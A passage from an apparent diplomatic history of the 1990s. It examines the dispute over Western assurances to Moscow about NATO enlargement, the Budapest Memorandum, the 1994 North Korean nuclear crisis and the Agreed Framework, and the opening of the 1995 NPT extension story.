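The more careful counts suggest that the United States intervened about twice as often after the Cold War, although they are weaker evidence of why. The end of Soviet opposition made many interventions easier, but the September 11 attacks also came in these years and led to the longest wars. Wohlforth regards the interventions as "permitted but not dictated by unipolarity". Rwanda fits his description, since the United States had the same primacy in April 1994 and chose not to intervene, a decision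 that counts of interventions leave out.

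## NATO enlargement and the dispute over what Moscow was told

While NATO was bombing and then policing Bosnia, the Clinton administration was deciding which countries to let into the alliance. Members agree under Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. NATO had 16 members in 1990 and has 32 now. Most of the newcomers once belonged to the Soviet Union or the Warsaw Pact, the alliance it led.

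Russian politicians have said since the 1990s that the United States promised not to let NATO enlarge. People who argue about that claim often conflate three episodes: conversations in Moscow in February 1990, the treaty on German unification that September, and a meeting with Yeltsin in October 1993.

### February 1990: "not an inch"

The Berlin Wall had been open for three months, and East Germany was about to hold an election that would probably lead to unification with West Germany. The United States wanted a united Germany in NATO but needed Soviet consent, because the Soviet Union had more than 300,000 troops in East Germany and, as a victor of the Second World War, legal rights over Germany's future.

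Hans-Dietrich Genscher, the West German foreign minister, looked for a formula Moscow could accept. On 31 January he said NATO should declare that it would not expand eastwards, "closer to the borders of the Soviet Union" (quoted by the political scientist James Goldgeier in *Promises Made, Promises Broken*, War on the Rocks, 2016). James Baker, the American secretary of state, took a version of this proposal to Moscow.

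The Gorbachev Foundation's *Record of Conversation between Mikhail Gorbachev and James Baker, February 9, 1990* is the Soviet account of their meeting. Baker said he understood the need for a guarantee that "not an inch of NATO's present military jurisdiction" would move east if American troops stayed in Germany as part of NATO. He then asked whether Gorbachev would prefer a united Germany outside NATO and without American troops, or one inside NATO with a guarantee that NATO's jurisdiction and troops would stay west of the existing line. Gorbachev said he would think it over, but that "a broadening of the NATO zone is not acceptable". Baker replied, "We agree with that."

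The next day Helmut Kohl, the West German chancellor, told Gorbachev that NATO "should not expand its scope", according to the Soviet record in the National Security Archive's *From the One-on-One Conversation of M S Gorbachev with H Kohl*. In the West German record, Kohl refers specifically to East German territory, as the historian Mark Kramer (2009) points out in *The Myth of a No-NATO-Enlargement Pledge to Russia*.

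Kramer argues that these conversations were only about Germany. No East European government had asked to join NATO, and none had even suggested closer ties until Hungary's foreign minister did on 20 February. Gorbachev had no reason to ask for a promise about Poland, because he expected the Warsaw Pact to survive and had told his advisers, two weeks before he met Baker, that German unification could be dragged out for years.

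Philip Zelikow, who worked on German unification for Bush's National Security Council staff, agrees with Kramer. He does so in Herbst, Zelikow and colleagues (2024), *European Security, NATO–Russia Relations, and the Post–Cold War Order*, a set of five commentaries on a book by the historian Mary Sarotte. Zelikow also helped to end Baker's offer. He and a colleague thought that having NATO cover only part of a member country would not work, so they drafted a letter for Bush that proposed a "special military status" for East Germany. Bush sent the letter to Kohl on 9 February, the day Baker was talking to Gorbachev. Baker had used Genscher's formula for about a week.

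Others think the assurances were broader, and Genscher, at least, was thinking beyond East Germany. An American cable of 4 February reported that he wanted to assure the Soviets that NATO would not extend to East Germany "nor anywhere else in Eastern Europe". Two days later he cited Poland as an example to the British foreign secretary, though the Soviets did not know what he had told the British. Zelikow attributes Genscher's position to his hope that a new pan-European system would soon absorb both alliances, leaving no NATO to enlarge.

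Joshua Shifrinson's *Deal or No Deal* (2016) concludes that American officials gave informal assurances against expansion while keeping the option open for themselves. Savranskaya and Blanton's *NATO Expansion* (2017), a study for the National Security Archive, describes "a cascade of assurances about Soviet security" that continued into 1991. That summer, NATO's secretary general, Manfred Wörner, told visiting Russian legislators that he and 13 of the 16 member states opposed expansion.

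Kramer has the better reading of the February conversations, but he overstates his case when he writes that no Soviet official ever raised Eastern Europe during the 1990 negotiations. In May Gorbachev told the French president that he had spoken to Baker about American sympathy for East Europeans who wanted to leave the Warsaw Pact and later join NATO. Petr Luňák, who also commented on Sarotte's book, uses the same remark against the Russian claim. Gorbachev did not mention a promise then, although he had good reason to if he believed he had one. In the 1990s he complained of a broken promise, but later he usually denied that he had received one.

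Gorbachev did receive a more general message that the new Europe would include the Soviet Union and that the United States would not seek "unilateral advantages" from events in Europe. It was unclear exactly what would break such a promise, but the Soviets could reasonably have thought that enlarging NATO without them would break it.

### What the treaty put in writing

The two German states and the four wartime victors signed the *Treaty on the Final Settlement with respect to Germany* (HMSO, 1991) in Moscow on 12 September 1990. Until Soviet troops left eastern Germany, which they were due to do by the end of 1994, Germany could station only units outside NATO's command there. After that, it could also station units assigned to NATO there, but without nuclear weapon carriers. The treaty barred foreign troops and nuclear weapons from being stationed or "deployed" in the east. Germany kept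 the right to belong to alliances.

NATO's jurisdiction therefore moved east to cover all of Germany, with limits on which troops and weapons could follow. The six governments argued over those limits word by word. According to an account published by the National Security Archive, they settled the meaning of "deployed" only on the day of the signing, and left Germany to interpret the word "in a reasonable and responsible way". They wrote nothing in the treaty about Poland, Hungary or any other country joining NATO.

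Gorbachev had focused on Germany and money. In May, Baker had given him nine assurances, including troop cuts in Europe and a more political role for NATO. West Germany later paid large sums towards the Soviet withdrawal. Kramer quotes Robert Gates, then Bush's deputy national security adviser, as recalling that "we were trying to bribe the Soviets out of Germany".

Yeltsin argued in 1993 that the "spirit" of the treaty ruled out expansion to the east. His argument has some logic, since it would be odd to keep foreign troops out of Leipzig but allow them in Warsaw. The State Department answered in 1996 that the treaty applied only to the former East Germany. This is legally correct, but the department did not address what Western leaders had said aloud. German diplomats had reached the same legal conclusion in 1993, and added that the Russian complaint had a "political and psychological substance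 we had to take seriously".

### What Christopher told Yeltsin

By 1993 Gorbachev, Baker and Bush had all left office. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic wanted to join NATO. When Yeltsin visited Warsaw that August, he seemed to accept that Poland could join, but three weeks later he wrote to Clinton to object.

Clinton's officials disagreed about enlarging NATO. State Department planners had drawn up a calendar that ended with Ukraine, Belarus and Russia joining in 2005. The Pentagon, which was cutting its forces, did not want to promise to defend more countries. It preferred what became the Partnership for Peace, a programme of joint exercises, planning and help with military reform. Every former Warsaw Pact state could join, including Russia, but none would get an Article 5 guarantee. In October Clinton's advisers agreed to propose the partnership and leave membership for later.

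Secretary of State Warren Christopher explained the plan to Yeltsin on 22 October at a country house outside Moscow. Christopher later wrote that Yeltsin had misunderstood him. But the National Security Archive's *Russian president led to believe Partnership for Peace was alternative to expanded* (2018) describes American notes of the meeting in which Yeltsin interrupts to check that Christopher means "a partnership and not a membership". Christopher answered, "Yes that is the case, there would not even be an associate status." Yeltsin called it "a stroke of genius". Christopher added only afterwards that the United States would look at membership "as a longer term eventuality".

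The Archive's researchers conclude that American officials misled Yeltsin. Goldgeier agrees that Christopher's conversation with Yeltsin was misleading but does not think Christopher made a promise or set out to deceive. Christopher and his Russia adviser, Strobe Talbott, opposed early enlargement and believed they had postponed it. Andrei Kozyrev, Yeltsin's foreign minister, later wrote that the Americans had told him plainly that the partnership was a path to enlargement, but the American notes of his own meeting with Christopher that day are much vaguer.

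Christopher did mention future membership, so he did not promise Yeltsin that it would never come. But Yeltsin had asked a direct question, and most people would have understood the answer as he did. The Russian complaint about 1993 is stronger than the one about 1990 because Christopher and Yeltsin were both talking about Eastern Europe.

### The decision to enlarge

Central European leaders kept pressing for NATO membership. In Prague in January 1994, Lech Wałęsa, the Polish president, told Clinton that Russia signed agreements with one hand and held a grenade in the other, and urged him to act while Russia was weak. The Czech president, Václav Havel, wanted full membership too but warned against isolating Russia. Clinton admitted to Havel that NATO's members had not agreed to defend the newcomers. Then he announced that the question was "no longer whether NATO will take on new members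 but when and how". Days later he told Yeltsin in Moscow that the Partnership for Peace was "the real thing now".

Anthony Lake, Clinton's national security adviser, and Richard Holbrooke, who took over European policy at the State Department in 1994, pushed for early enlargement. William Perry, the defence secretary, wanted to go slowly and rely on the Partnership for Peace, which could include both Russia and Ukraine. He learned at a White House meeting on 21 December 1994 that Clinton had decided to enlarge NATO soon after the 1996 elections.

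Clinton backed enlargement for several reasons. Zelikow mentions a sense of obligation to Poland, the Democrats' heavy defeat in the 1994 congressional elections, and the ambition of Lake and Holbrooke after two frustrating years. He thinks enlargement met no military need at the time. Luňák gives more weight to events in Russia, where Yeltsin had shelled his own parliament in October 1993 and sent troops into Chechnya in December 1994. American primacy made enlargement possible, since Russia was too weak to stop it, but the initial demand came from countries that feared Russia would recover.

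### Budapest, December 1994

In September 1994 Clinton told Yeltsin that NATO would expand but that he would never "spring this" on him. On 1 December NATO's foreign ministers announced a study of how new members could join. Kozyrev had come to Brussels to sign Russia's partnership documents but refused to sign them. Four days later, at a European security summit in Budapest, Yeltsin warned in front of Clinton and the other leaders that Europe was in danger of plunging into a "cold peace".

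According to documents published by the National Security Archive (2021), the American ambassador in Moscow, Thomas Pickering, blamed the outburst partly on Russian politics, since parties of every kind opposed early expansion. He also thought Moscow had noticed that Washington was describing its plans one way to Russia and another to its allies.

Clinton had expected good publicity from Budapest, because he was also there to sign an agreement on Ukraine's nuclear weapons. Ukraine had inherited about 1,900 long-range Soviet warheads, though Moscow still controlled the means of firing them. In the Budapest Memorandum, Ukraine agreed to give them up, and the United States, Britain and Russia made several promises in return:

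- They would respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, and would not attack it or threaten it with force.
- They would not use economic pressure to make Ukraine serve their own interests.
- They would ask the UN Security Council to help Ukraine if another state attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons.
- They would consult if anyone questioned whether these promises were being kept.

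In the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, the United States, Britain and Russia did not promise to defend Ukraine. The Americans insisted on the word "assurances" because they used "guarantee" for a commitment to fight, as in NATO's Article 5. Yeltsin had said he was ready to sign guarantees, and the Russian and Ukrainian versions use a word that normally means "guarantee". The promise to go to the Security Council covered only nuclear threats, and Russia had a veto there.

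Russia broke the Budapest Memorandum in 2014 when it seized Crimea. American and British ministers met their Ukrainian counterpart in Paris to consult, but Russia's foreign minister would not join them. The United States and Britain had kept to what they signed, but many Ukrainians thought they had been promised much more.

Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep nuclear weapons, because Russia might attack it and no Western country would guarantee its safety. He was right on both points. But Ukraine was poor, it did not control the missiles, and keeping them would have set it against Washington as well as Moscow.

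### The rounds of enlargement

Clinton tried to make enlargement easier for Yeltsin to accept. When they met in Moscow in May 1995, Yeltsin said he saw "nothing but humiliation" for Russia in it, but the two agreed to delay any expansion until after both countries' 1996 presidential elections. Russia then took up its place in the Partnership for Peace. Clinton also brought Russia into the annual summits of the leading industrial democracies, which became the G-8.

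In May 1997 NATO and Russia signed the Founding Act, which set up a joint council where Russia could speak but could not veto NATO's decisions. NATO declared that it had "no intention, no plan and no reason" to put nuclear weapons in new member states. It also said that "in the current and foreseeable security environment" it saw no need to station substantial combat forces there permanently. These statements were political and not legally binding. Two months later NATO invited the first three of these new members to join.

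| Year | New members | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland | 19 |
| 2004 | Bulgaria, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia | 26 |
| 2009 | Albania, Croatia | 28 |
| 2017 | Montenegro | 29 |
| 2020 | North Macedonia | 30 |
| 2023 | Finland | 31 |
| 2024 | Sweden | 32 |

In the commentaries by Herbst and colleagues, Daniel Hamilton points out that NATO moved no forces into the new member states until after Russia attacked Ukraine in 2014, and then sent only small units that rotated in and out. This is one of the better examples of strategic restraint in the period. Russia could not have stopped NATO from putting divisions in Poland in 1999, although few Western governments wanted to pay for them.

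The 2004 round included the three Baltic states, which had been part of the Soviet Union. Putin disliked it but kept working with NATO. Russia continued to reduce its forces in the west of the country until 2014, though more slowly after 2010.

At NATO's Bucharest summit in April 2008, George W. Bush wanted to give Ukraine and Georgia formal plans for joining. Germany and France refused. As a compromise, the leaders withheld the plans but declared that the two countries "will become members of NATO", without setting a date. The declaration gave Moscow a reason to act before they joined and left them unprotected in the meantime. Russia went to war with Georgia four months later.

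### Did enlargement make Russia hostile?

George Kennan, the diplomat who designed the policy of containing the Soviet Union, warned in 1997 that enlargement would be the worst American mistake since the Cold War. He expected it to strengthen Russian nationalists, damage Russian democracy and bring back Cold War tensions. Mearsheimer argued in 2014 that the West was mainly to blame for the crisis in Ukraine, since any great power would resist a rival alliance moving up to its border. In his view, Putin took Crimea partly because he feared NATO would one day put a naval base there.

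There is good evidence that Russians resented enlargement from the start, years before Putin took power. In October 1993, before Christopher's visit, the senior American diplomat in Moscow warned that the subject was "neuralgic to the Russians" and that they would see expansion without them as "neo-containment". By 1996 a large majority of the lower house of parliament had joined a group opposed to enlargement.

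Yet Russia was putting military pressure on its neighbours before NATO decided to enlarge, which is the main objection that John Herbst, a former American ambassador to Ukraine, makes to Sarotte's account. From the early 1990s Moscow backed separatists in Georgia and Moldova, sometimes with Russian troops who stayed as "peacekeepers". Herbst and Charles Gati, a State Department planner under Clinton, also stress that Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine, the countries Russia attacked, were all outside NATO.

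Mearsheimer can also explain that last fact. He would say that Russia attacked Georgia and Ukraine because they were moving towards NATO, while Herbst would say it attacked them because they were not yet members. The timing of the attacks helps to choose between these explanations. The Georgian war fits Mearsheimer's account fairly well because it came so soon after Bucharest. Crimea fits it less well, because Ukraine had been officially non-aligned since 2010, few Ukrainians wanted to join NATO, and the crisis began over a trade and political agreement with the European Union. In 2022 Ukraine's membership was again a distant prospect, though Russia had demanded a written ban on it weeks before invading.

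Finland is also a problem for Mearsheimer's argument. Russia's land border with NATO more than doubled when Finland joined, but Putin had said that this posed no direct threat, and Russia moved troops away from Finland to fight in Ukraine. Putin seems to have cared much more about controlling Ukraine than about the length of that border. Mearsheimer's 1993 article also weakens his later argument, because he was already worried about a Russian attack on Ukraine when enlargement was only an idea.

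Russians had grievances besides NATO enlargement. Zelikow thinks the Kosovo war did more damage in the 1990s, and that Russia's economic collapse did even more because Russians associated it with American advice. Later grievances included the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the invasion of Iraq, and popular revolts in Georgia and Ukraine that Putin blamed on the West.

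In *Not One Inch*, Sarotte rejects Putin's story of a broken promise and thinks enlargement was justified, but she believes Clinton abandoned the Partnership for Peace too early. She argues that a longer partnership would have kept Russia involved and avoided drawing a line that left Ukraine on the wrong side. Zelikow finds this convincing. Luňák replies that Russia objected to enlargement at any speed, so waiting would only have left Central Europe exposed for longer. Hamilton adds that NATO did not rush, since it admitted three countries in eight years.

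Luňák is probably right that delay would not have won Russian approval. But the pace mattered to Yeltsin, who asked for a postponement and settled for one. Nobody can test Sarotte's alternative, and most of the Russian archives for these years are still closed. On the available evidence, enlargement embittered relations and weakened the Russians who wanted to work with the West, but it does not explain why Russia wanted to dominate its neighbours. The worst American mistake was at Bucharest, where Bush and his allies promised membership that they were not prepared to provide.

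### Why so little was in writing

American officials knew that a spoken assurance would bind them less than a written one. In the spring of 1995, an adviser reminded Clinton that he had told Yeltsin enlargement would not be rushed, would bring no surprises, and would neither threaten nor exclude Russia (U.S. Department of State, *May 10*). The adviser added a fifth point, that Russia would have no veto. He also warned that a letter signed by Clinton "cannot go as far as" unsigned papers or oral notes. Kozyrev had asked for written assurances that NATO would not act on new members before the Russian elections, but the Americans would give them only orally.

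Clinton kept that promise. It was specific, it expired within two years, and he wanted Yeltsin re-elected anyway. Bush also carried out his unilateral nuclear cuts of 1991 without a treaty, because he wanted to make them. The vaguer assurances about Russia's place in Europe were not kept as well. The officials who gave them left office, their successors had other priorities, and each side remembered the parts of the conversations that suited it.

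Putting a promise in writing helps mainly by making clear what it covers. Germany has kept foreign combat units out of its east since the last Russian troops left in 1994, and when Russia complained in 2024 about allied officers at a new naval headquarters in Rostock, the two governments had a text to argue over. The Budapest Memorandum was also in writing, but it did not protect Ukraine because no signatory had agreed to fight if another broke it. A weaker state can fairly treat a leader's unwritten assurance as evidence of what that leader intends at the time, but it has little reason to expect the next government to honour the assurance once doing so becomes inconvenient.

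## The 1994 North Korean crisis and the decision not to strike

In 1994, while Clinton's officials were persuading Ukraine to give up the Soviet warheads on its soil, they were trying to stop North Korea from building its own. That June, the United States and North Korea came close to war. North Korea was poor, had lost its Soviet protector, and had at most one or two nuclear weapons. The Pentagon was sure it could destroy the country's nuclear plants from the air, but Clinton never ordered a strike.

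### From reactors to bombs

North Korea built a small reactor at Yongbyon, about 100 kilometres north of its capital, from declassified British blueprints and started it up in the mid-1980s. It ran on natural uranium, some of which turns into plutonium inside the reactor. A chemical process called reprocessing separates the plutonium from the spent fuel for use in a bomb. According to Brookings' *A Cornered Dog Will Sometimes Bite*, North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 after the Soviet Union promised it four power plants. As a member it had to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear sites, but it delayed inspections until 1992.

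The inspectors soon found signs that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The North had shut the reactor down for about 70 days in 1989, long enough to remove some fuel. American intelligence concluded that it might have "one, possibly two" bombs. The arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis points out in 38 North's *Revisiting the Agreed Framework* that this was a worst-case estimate. It assumed about 8.5 kilograms of hidden plutonium, but the real amount could have been a few grams.

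The reactor's power gives a rough estimate of how much more plutonium it could make. It was designed to produce 5 megawatts of electricity, which means about 20 to 25 megawatts of heat. In this type of reactor, each megawatt of heat sustained for a day leaves roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium in the fuel, so 300 days of running would produce 5.4 to 6.8 kilograms. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos National Laboratory who visited Yongbyon several times, used a figure of 6 kilograms in *North Korea Hinge Points* (Hecker and Serbin 2021). North Korea was also building two much larger reactors. The table converts his estimates into numbers of bombs, assuming 5 kilograms of plutonium for each.

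| Reactor | Plutonium a year | Bombs a year | State in early 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yongbyon, 5 megawatts | 6 kg | 1 | Running |
| Yongbyon, 50 megawatts | 56 kg | 11 | Under construction |
| Taechon, 200 megawatts | 220 kg | 44 | Under construction |
| All three | 282 kg | 56 | |

According to *Beyond the Agreed Framework* (Sokolski, 2002), a skilled designer could make a bomb with 3 or 4 kilograms of plutonium, so North Korea might have made more bombs from the same supply.

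The immediate worry in 1994 was the fuel already in the small reactor. Its 8,000 rods held 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, enough for five or six bombs. If North Korea had reprocessed them and kept the reactor running until the end of 2002, it would have had enough plutonium for about 15 bombs. If it had also finished its two larger reactors in six years and run them at full power for two years, they would have made enough for another 110.

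American officials' estimates of how many bombs the later freeze prevented range from about 50 to more than 100, mostly because they depend on when the big reactors would have been ready. The higher figure probably overestimates how quickly North Korea could have finished them. The economy was shrinking fast, and the Taechon reactor's outer walls were still unfinished in 2002.

### The strike plan

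North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal while it talked to the United States. In May 1994 it began unloading fuel rods from the reactor. The inspectors wanted to tag the rods as they came out, because a rod's position and radioactivity would help show whether North Korea had removed fuel in 1989. The North Koreans refused and shuffled the rods. Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, recalled in Frontline's *Robert Gallucci* (2003) that he then broke off the talks, as he had warned he would.

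William Perry, the defence secretary, had ordered a plan to destroy Yongbyon with conventional weapons. The plan called for cruise missiles and F-117 stealth aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former Defense Secretary William Perry on why we didn't go to war* (2017). Ashton Carter, then an assistant defence secretary, said in Frontline's *Ashton Carter* (2003) that planners studied each building to find where a bomb would bring it down. The reactor was the hardest target because it contained graphite, which burns, and a fire could have spread radioactive material as it did at Chernobyl. Carter was "absolutely confident" that a strike could avoid this, bury the plutonium under the collapsed reactor and set the programme back many years.

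The strike had to come before North Korea moved the fuel rods, and it could not have destroyed any plutonium hidden since 1989. But Perry objected mainly because of how North Korea might respond. It had about a million soldiers near the border and thousands of guns aimed at Seoul. In Frontline's *William Perry* (2003), he said a strike was quite likely to lead to a conventional war, so he set the plan aside without rejecting it. The first Bush administration had also considered force, and even Cheney opposed it, according to the National Security Archive (2017).

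### How many people would have died

The best-known estimate is that a war would have killed or wounded 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops in its first three months. An Associated Press story on infonews.ca attributes these Pentagon figures to *The Two Koreas*, a history by the journalist Don Oberdorfer. The figures leave out civilians and North Koreans, and people sometimes misquote them as deaths alone.

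General Gary Luck, the American commander in Korea, told Clinton to remember two numbers, "one million, one trillion". He meant a million people killed and a trillion dollars spent, according to Mosettig's (2014) report from a reunion of the officials involved, *20 years later, commemorating a war averted*. Ashton Carter spoke of "many, many tens of thousands of deaths". He thought North Korea's army would collapse within weeks, whereas Luck expected to need six months to reach the Chinese border.

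These figures are for a full war, and nobody knew how likely North Korea was to respond to a strike by starting one, since that would have ended its regime. Ashton Carter thought the risk worth taking, given the danger of a nuclear-armed North Korea. South Korea, which would have suffered most, disagreed. In April its defence minister told Perry, "If there is another war, the country will be totally wiped out," according to records published by the National Security Archive (2014). Perry assured him that the United States would not start a war.

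Monteiro held that only nuclear weapons could deter the United States in these years. North Korea in 1994 is at least a partial exception, because its artillery, though old and cheap, could reach Seoul, an allied capital with millions of people.

### Sanctions, troops and Jimmy Carter

By June the administration was collecting Security Council votes for sanctions instead. But North Korea said it would treat sanctions as an act of war. Its negotiator reminded Gallucci that the United Nations had fought his country in the Korean War, which had ended with an armistice and no peace treaty.

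Perry therefore wanted more American troops in South Korea before any vote, to deter an attack and reduce casualties if one came. But North Korean generals had a reason to attack before the reinforcements arrived, because in 1990 Iraq had let the United States build up its forces for six months and then lost the war.

On 16 June, Perry was presenting Clinton with three options for reinforcement when Jimmy Carter, the former president, telephoned from North Korea. Carter had a standing invitation from the country's leader, Kim Il Sung, and Clinton had let him go with some misgivings. Carter asked for Gallucci, who had briefed him before the trip. He said Kim would freeze the programme and let the inspectors stay if talks resumed. Carter was about to announce this on CNN.

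Several people in the room were angry, because the announcement would make it hard for Clinton to refuse. They decided to accept if North Korea also left the small reactor switched off, so that it made no new plutonium. North Korea quickly agreed, and on 22 June Clinton suspended the push for sanctions. Kim died in July, but the talks continued under his son, Kim Jong Il.

Perry had already put aside the plan to bomb Yongbyon, so nobody at the meeting was deciding whether to strike. The danger was that sanctions and reinforcements might start a war by miscalculation.

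It is harder to say whether American pressure produced the agreement. Perry called his approach "coercive diplomacy" and thought the threat of force essential. The Arms Control Association's *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis* argues that nearly three years of coercion had failed and that cooperation then succeeded. North Korea had offered to trade its reactors for Western ones as early as July 1993, before the worst of the crisis, so the threats may have affected the timing of the agreement more than its terms.

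### The Agreed Framework

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October 1994. North Korea would give up its reactors in stages. In return, an American-led consortium would build it two light-water reactors, the type that most of the world's nuclear power stations use. Extracting plutonium from these is harder to hide, because the operator has to shut the reactor down to remove the fuel. Light-water reactors also need enriched uranium, which North Korea would have had to buy abroad.

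| Promise | Who made it | What had happened by early 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the small reactor, the reprocessing plant and work on the two larger reactors, under inspection | North Korea | Kept for eight years |
| Store the spent fuel safely and eventually send it abroad | North Korea | Stored, but never sent |
| Provide two 1,000-megawatt light-water reactors by a target date of 2003 | United States, through the consortium | Years behind, neither finished |
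| Supply 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was running | United States, through the consortium | Mostly delivered, often late, then stopped |
| Reduce trade barriers, open liaison offices and move towards full diplomatic relations | Both | Little progress on trade, no offices |
| Give a formal assurance against the threat or use of nuclear weapons | United States | In doubt after a leaked Pentagon review named North Korea as a possible target |
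| Carry out a 1992 agreement with South Korea that banned uranium enrichment | North Korea | Broken in secret |
| Stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accept full inspections before key reactor parts arrived | North Korea | Left the treaty in January 2003, before the inspections were due |
| Dismantle the old reactors as the new ones were completed | North Korea | Stage never reached |

Both sides carried out most of the practical steps but few of the political ones. Gallucci did not think the United States had broken the agreement, and blamed North Korea for the lack of liaison offices. Hecker was more critical of Washington, particularly over the slow construction and the lack of economic relations.

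Money caused many of the delays. South Korea and Japan had agreed to pay for most of the reactors, which would cost about $5 billion. Republicans won control of Congress less than three weeks after the signing, and many of them considered the agreement a bribe. Congress would not pay for the reactors. It effectively limited American funding for the consortium to $30 million a year, according to Christopher Lawrence's *Normalization by Other Means* (2020). Perry had to use emergency defence money for some of the first oil. Because the agreement was not a treaty, the Senate had never voted on it and felt little obligation to support it.

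### The collapse in 2002

In August 1998 North Korea fired a long-range missile over Japan. Clinton asked Perry, who had left office, to review American policy, and Perry proposed a wider deal that would also cover missiles. By late 2000 the two governments were close to an agreement on missiles, though they still disagreed about how to verify it. Kim Jong Il invited Clinton to visit and conclude it, but Clinton spent his last weeks in office on Middle East peace talks.

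George W. Bush was more hostile to North Korea. In January 2002 he grouped it with Iraq and Iran in an "axis of evil". That summer his administration received intelligence that North Korea was buying large quantities of equipment for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Enrichment was a second route to the bomb, and much easier to hide than a reactor. The CIA expected North Korea to have a plant that could make enough enriched uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade.

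American officials confronted the North Koreans in October. According to the Carnegie Endowment, North Korea reportedly admitted to the programme, then denied it and blamed a translation error. In 2010 North Korea showed Hecker a modern centrifuge hall, so it either had a programme when it denied having one or started one soon afterwards.

The administration could have kept the plutonium freeze and demanded a new agreement on uranium, but it stopped the oil shipments. John Bolton, a senior State Department official, later called the intelligence "the hammer I had been looking for to shatter the Agreed Framework". North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, restarted the reactor and reprocessed the stored fuel. The United States, which was preparing to invade Iraq, did not use force against North Korea. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

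Hecker estimated North Korea's arsenal at the end of each presidency from the amount of bomb material the country could have made. These estimates are very uncertain, and some of the material may not be in finished weapons.

| Year | Bombs North Korea could have made | Nuclear tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2008 | 4 to 6 | 1 |
| 2016 | about 25 | 5 |
| 2020 | about 45 (range 20 to 60) | 6 |

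His estimate that North Korea had no nuclear weapons in 2000 differs from the American intelligence judgement that it had one or two. In January 2025 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that North Korea had assembled about 50 warheads and had material for up to 40 more.

### Appeasement, commitment or a wasted freeze?

Senator John McCain called the Agreed Framework appeasement and said he would have used force if necessary. Gallucci disagreed but respected the answer, because most critics had no clear alternative. Some critics hoped that sanctions would bring down the regime, but Perry saw no sign that they would, let alone before North Korea had built its bombs. Some American officials also expected the regime to collapse before they had to finish the reactors, but it has survived for more than thirty years since.

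Sokolski objected more carefully, calculating in 2002 that North Korea might have 10 to 40 weapons by 2009 even with the freeze, mainly from uranium. Ending the freeze would add 45 to 60, but he saw little military difference between a few dozen weapons and a hundred. His forecast was much too high. Hecker's estimate for 2008 was only four to six weapons, even though the freeze had ended. North Korea's enrichment programme developed more slowly than Sokolski feared, so the freeze on plutonium was more valuable than he thought.

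Lawrence thinks the reactors were a way to hold both sides to the agreement, and that critics and supporters alike have misunderstood them as a reward. If North Korea had only wanted electricity, coal-fired plants would have been cheaper and quicker to build. He describes a commitment problem, in which both sides want a bargain but one expects the other to break it later. Once North Korea had given up its plutonium, the United States would have had little reason to keep its promises. A half-built reactor worth billions of dollars would have given the builders a reason to continue, and a finished one would have made North Korea depend on foreign fuel and expertise, so it would have had much to lose by returning to weapons.

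This explains why the negotiators spent months arguing about who would build the reactors and in what order the two sides would act. It also suggests that Congress weakened the agreement by leaving most of the bill to South Korea and Japan, since the United States then had little to lose by abandoning it. But two American officials whom Lawrence interviewed thought the choice of reactor was a North Korean whim, and nobody outside North Korea can check its leaders' motives.

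The secret enrichment is the hardest part of the story to interpret. Lawrence dates the renewed purchases to 1997, when the reactor project was already in trouble, and sees them as insurance against its failure. The CIA put the date at about 2000. Sokolski cites a defector who said that Pakistani engineers were already helping in 1994. That would suggest that North Korea never meant to comply, but it is one man's testimony. Insurance also does not explain why North Korea helped Syria build a plutonium-producing reactor or sent Libya uranium prepared for enrichment.

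Hecker believes that North Korea pursued both diplomacy and weapons throughout. It kept working on bomb design during the freeze, which is why it could probably build a weapon within a year of ending the freeze. He still considers the American decision to abandon the agreement in 2002 a serious mistake, because the freeze had stopped the most advanced part of the programme. Gallucci also thought that North Korea had cheated. But he had never trusted it, and he judged the agreement by whether the United States would be better off with it even if North Korea cheated without being detected.

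By that test the Agreed Framework was worth keeping. North Korea still had a secret programme that was years from producing a bomb, but the agreement kept it from using plutonium that it could have reprocessed within months. The Bush administration was right that North Korea had broken its word, but it responded by giving up the part of the agreement that North Korea was still keeping.

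## The permanent Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1998 tests in India and Pakistan

In 1993, North Korea threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members had until 1995 to decide how long it would last. The Clinton administration wanted to make the treaty permanent and succeeded in May 1995. Three years later India and Pakistan, which had never joined, tested nuclear weapons. American law required harsh sanctions against both, but Washington began to relax them within weeks.

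### The bargain

The treaty took effect in 1970 and has two classes of members. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China may keep nuclear weapons because each had exploded one before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material. In return they have a right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, by no fixed deadline. Any member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

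Washington and Moscow had wanted a permanent treaty from the start. Italy, West Germany and others did not want to give up nuclear weapons forever while five countries kept them. The negotiators compromised on 25 years, after which a majority of members would extend the treaty either indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. States without nuclear weapons were the great majority of members, so they would have one good chance to bargain.

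### How the treaty became permanent

American officials feared that Iraq or Iran might acquire nuclear weapons if the treaty lapsed, according to *Extending the NPT?* (Onderco and Nuti 2020), the record of a reunion of diplomats who had negotiated the extension. The other nuclear powers and America's allies also supported indefinite extension. But many developing countries in the Non-Aligned Movement thought the nuclear powers had done too little to disarm. Several wanted to renew the treaty for 25 years at a time to keep some leverage. A few months before the conference, Western diplomats still did not have enough votes.

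The United States lobbied hard. When the Mexican and Venezuelan delegates put forward alternatives, the White House asked Mexico to silence its delegate and Venezuela to remove its delegate. In February 1995 Clinton and Colin Powell, by then retired from the army, each wrote to President Nelson Mandela of South Africa.

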